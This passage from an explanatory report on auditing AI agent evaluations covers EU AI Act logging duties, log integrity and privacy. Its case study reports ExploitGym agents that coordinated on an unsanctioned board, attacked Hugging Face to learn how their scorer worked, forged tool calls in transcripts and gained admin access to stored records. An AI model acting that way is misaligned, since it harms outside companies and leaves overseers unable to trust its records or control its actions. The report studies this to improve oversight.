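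| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |

Other EU or national laws, particularly on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. According to Springlex's copy of the law, *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), the recorded events must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support the provider's monitoring under Article 72 and the deployer's monitoring under Article 26.

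Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the results.

The article doesn't list prompts, tool arguments, model versions or judge scores, so the hiring agent's provider has to work out which of them the three purposes require. A complaint about a rejected application would be hard to investigate without the text the agent read, but the provider could reasonably store that text elsewhere and put a reference to it in the log.

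#### No accuracy standard for scores

None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy for an evaluation score. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum level for all systems, and no standard for how consistent an LLM judge's verdicts must be or how closely they must match people's.

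Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the provider to describe the metrics it used and explain why they suit the system. An authority could therefore challenge a hiring agent's 95% faithfulness score by asking why faithfulness to an applicant's CV shows that the agent treated the applicant correctly. Meeting the logging requirements in Article 12 would not make the score reliable, because the provider could record every required event and still calculate the score with an inaccurate LLM judge.

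#### Dates after the 2026 amendments

According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the hiring agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Articles 19 and 26 are in the same chapter and follow the same timetable. Article 72 is in another chapter, but it also concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

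The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gives late technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26. But they require the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit certain duties, potentially including logging, because existing product law already gives equivalent protection.

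They also changed Article 72, which originally required the Commission to set a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan by February 2026. The article now requires guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Until then, providers have little official detail on what a good plan should contain.

#### The logging standards

Two standards are meant to help fill this gap. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and EN 18229-1 is a European standard that refers to it. The German technical association VDE describes EN 18229-1 as the one of the two intended for harmonisation under the Act. If the EU accepts a standard as harmonised, providers that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

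*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while EN 18229-1 was still at the earlier stage of public enquiry. DIN's project page for *Artificial intelligence*, the German version of ISO/IEC 24970, gives the international document a 2026 date but still labels the European text a final draft. *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, an iTeh Standards listing from the European text's enquiry stage, gives 14 June 2027 as the European publication date. If that date holds, providers of hiring systems will have less than six months to apply the final text before the duties begin.

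These standards concern which events to log and how. EN 18229-1 covers logging for monitoring by providers and deployers, using risk management to choose which events to log, and special rules for biometric identification. A provider could follow it closely and still have no evidence that its judge's scores were correct.

### What signed and linked logs can show

Whoever relies on a log also needs to know whether someone has changed it. One common protection is to link the records with hashes. If $r_i$ is the $i$th record and $H$ is the hash function, each new hash also covers the previous one:

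$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

An employee might try to hide the toaster mistake by changing K-2270 to K-2207 in the stored refund call. The record would then no longer match its hash, and correcting that hash would change every later hash in the chain. An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. The shop can detect this if it regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor, because the recalculated chain would conflict with the auditor's copy.

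A digital signature adds evidence of who approved a record, because only someone with a secret key can produce the signature. If the employee also has the key, they can sign the false version. If the shop sends a hash to the auditor only once an hour, someone could also change a record between hashes without being detected.

Neither method shows that the original log was complete or accurate. If nobody instrumented the order lookup, the remaining six records will still form a valid chain. If the refund tool reported `accepted: true` for a payment that later failed, the signature will protect that misleading result just as it would a correct one.

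To check that the traces are complete, the shop needs a record that the agent's software did not produce. If the payment company lists 1,012 refunds in March and the traces contain 1,000, at least 12 are missing from the traces. Even if the totals are equal, the shop should match individual refunds, because a duplicate span could offset a missing refund.

Vispute and Kadam propose an automatic version of this comparison. Separate programs record the agent's tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and save the records in a directory that the agent can't modify. After the run, another program compares these records with the agent's own account and calculates a fidelity score from 0 to 1. The score's components include the share of calls that the agent invented and the share that it left out. The comparison can establish what the agent did, but the agent's account is still the only source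 for its reasons. The comparison also works only if the agent can't take control of the recording software.

### Who controls the records

Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control. If the hiring agent's provider hosts it, the provider may hold the traces while the shop holds only the shortlist of applicants. The company behind the underlying model may hold reasoning text that neither the provider nor the shop can read. Someone investigating a rejected application could need records from all three.

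The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The requirement covers suppliers of models, tools and services, but not suppliers of publicly available free and open-source tools, such as DeepEval. A provider that uses such a tool can inspect the code, but can't rely on this rule to get help with it.

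Under Article 21, a public authority can make a reasoned request for the logs that a provider controls. The amendments also give the European Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Private auditors have no comparable right under these articles, so their contract determines what they can read. An auditor who receives only a dashboard export can check the arithmetic but can't rescore a reply or look for missing spans.

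#### Retention and privacy

Six months of logs can be too little to investigate a problem that emerges slowly. Suppose an applicant notices after a year that the shop has rejected every candidate from one training college. The provider has to keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, so the reported accuracy would still be available, but the logs from the rejected applications might be gone.

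Keeping everything for longer would create a large store of personal data. The European Union confirms in its amendments that data protection law applies to personal data companies process to meet their duties under the Act. A legal duty to keep logs therefore doesn't allow a company to store every applicant's CV indefinitely.

Evaluation can spread this data further. Lucas and colleagues point out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a data processing agreement when a company sends personal data to an outside processor. A hosted tracing product and a hosted LLM judge may each count as one. A company that runs the tracing software on its own server may therefore still need an agreement if the judge receives the text through another company's service.

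As a compromise, the company can store sensitive text separately and keep only its hash in the linked log, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. It should add a secret random value to the text before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess short texts and test whether their hashes match. Nobody can rescore deleted text, so the company would have to complete any planned checks of the judge before deleting it.

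### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

An investigation in August 2026 shows how much people can learn from agent records under unusually good conditions. The previous month, OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

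*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the incident from OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

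#### What the investigators received

OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering a single agent's run. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, which outside investigators rarely get, but not the times of individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

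The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. Such a set can help establish what attackers did, but not how common the attack was among agents that used the board. After the investigators reported gaps in this evidence, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected by searching for agents that had interacted with the board. Some of these overlapped with the first set.

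To measure coverage, Wijk and colleagues then took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that created each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant board activity. A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty. If they had matched 98 of the 100 messages, for example, the 95% interval would run from 93% to 99%.

The transcripts contained slightly less of the activity itself, just over 90%. Resets had removed parts of some runs, and an unknown share of the transcripts seem to end too early. Agents also sent messages through services that the board's records didn't cover, although the investigators believe these were a small minority.

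#### What they established

The records strongly support claims about what happened. Wijk and colleagues could trace when the agents found the board, how they divided up work and when they turned to Hugging Face. The researchers attribute about 95% of the participating agents to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

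The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted:

| Group | Share that joined |
|---|---|
| All agents that OpenAI launched in the test (tens of thousands) | At most a few percent |
| Agents that used the board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Agents already active on the board when the attack began (533) | Over 90% |

All three figures describe the same incident, and they are not estimates of how often OpenAI's agents attack other companies in general. Because the agents shared information and influenced one another, 700 participants in one coordinated attack are much closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

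The cause is less certain. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues argue that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but they had no access to the research model, so they could not rerun it with only solvable tasks. The investigation also did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine the role of training and assess whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months.

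#### Altered records and unreliable analysis

Some agents altered the evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, each of which contained a tool call with a false command or result on record. The agents' reasoning indicates that they wanted to deceive the scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They found no sign of larger deceptions but can't rule them out, because a more successful alteration would be harder to detect.

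They also found no case in which an agent deleted messages from the board. But agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. Regular hashes of the board's messages, stored outside the agents' reach, could have shown whether anyone later altered them. A signed log would not have prevented the false tool calls, because the information was already wrong when the system recorded it.

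The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face project without making clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues checked samples of its work but expect some errors remain. They also could not rule out that the model had deliberately deceived them, since other instances of it had taken part in the attack.

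#### The terms of access

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would be effective. The report provides good evidence of what happened, but it can't support a claim that OpenAI's systems are now safe.

Wijk and colleagues disclosed these terms and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They stand by those conclusions, but acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and argued for access like that of the US agency that investigates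 transport accidents. This is one person's opinion, but the weakness is real, because OpenAI could decide whether to invite the investigators back, and their second and third visits greatly improved the evidence.

### Continuous oversight or false assurance

Some researchers want overseers to continuously use telemetry (the data software sends about its own operation), not only after an incident. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) argues that periodic audits are poorly suited to AI systems. The screenshots and documents that employees collect may be out of date by the time an auditor reads them. Developers can also add an AI feature without telling the compliance team.

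One proposed system regularly scans data from LangSmith and Datadog and registers any AI system that is missing from the company's inventory. Other programs use temporary, read-only access to check settings, such as whether the company has configured a required control. A language model then turns the passed checks into compliance reports. To protect privacy, these programs don't collect source code, prompts or personal data from requests.

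This approach could work well for claims about events and settings. If the shop's marketing team starts using a new model in April, a daily scan might find it that month instead of at the next annual audit. The scan could also show that nobody had run an evaluator for a week. Both findings are useful, and neither depends on the accuracy of an LLM judge.

But the scan can find only systems that send data to the products it monitors. Bandara and colleagues give the example of developers who call a model with a personal access key. If those developers also never set up tracing, the scan may miss their system. The company could look for such systems in its invoices and network records, although calls billed to a personal account might not appear in the invoices.

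The privacy protection also limits what the scan can verify. Without access to prompts and answers, it can confirm that a judge returned a score of 0.9, but not that the score was right. If the platform reports that "faithfulness monitoring is active", a manager could easily mistake this for evidence that the answers are faithful. Checking more often would not catch the kinds of failure that the judge consistently misses.

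The Hugging Face case supports parts of both positions. Without stored transcripts, the investigators could have established very little. But the attack continued for days while the records accumulated, and the agents had access until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The investigators also needed a second record to estimate how much the transcripts covered. Continuous telemetry is therefore worth having, but an overseer should treat its scores as unverified until someone independent has compared a sample of them with human judgments and outside records.

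### What an auditable report should state

Lucas and colleagues propose three requirements for credible evaluation: checking metric implementations against one another, reporting a judge's variance and bias, and publishing enough of the method for others to verify the result. For a report on a live application, these requirements and the problems in the preceding sections suggest the following contents:

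1. The claim, the intended use, the dates, the version of the application and the definition of failure, including any threshold and when the company chose it.
2. The versions of the tracing and evaluation tools, the metric's settings and scoring prompt, the exact judge model, and any changes during the period.
3. The components that produced spans, the sampling rule, and an estimate of how much activity the traces contain, based on a comparison with another record.
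4. The number of runs with missing, shortened, redacted or unreadable data, and how the calculation treated them.
5. The judge's agreement with people, shown as a full table of verdicts, with an explanation of how the company chose the labelled runs and how well the people agreed with one another.
6. An interval for each important figure, the judge's repeatability, and the result under other reasonable scoring rules.
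7. Who could alter the records, who selected the evidence, what the auditor could read, and who paid for the work.

The fourth item can change the conclusion even when the share of missing data looks small. Suppose the payment and billing records show that the refund agent handled 10,400 runs in March, but the judge scored only 10,000. The corrected failure rate for the scored runs is 2%, with an interval from 0.5% to 3.4%. If all 400 unscored runs also failed, the upper end for the whole month would be

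$$\frac{0.034 \times 10{,}000 + 400}{10{,}400} \approx 7.1\%$$

That assumption is extreme, but the shop can't dismiss it just because 4% of runs lack scores. The runs that crashed or produced unreadable output may be the most likely to have failed. If people reviewed a random 100 of the 400 and found three failures, the shop could replace the assumption with an estimate. If nobody stored the text of those runs, the shop should report the wider range.
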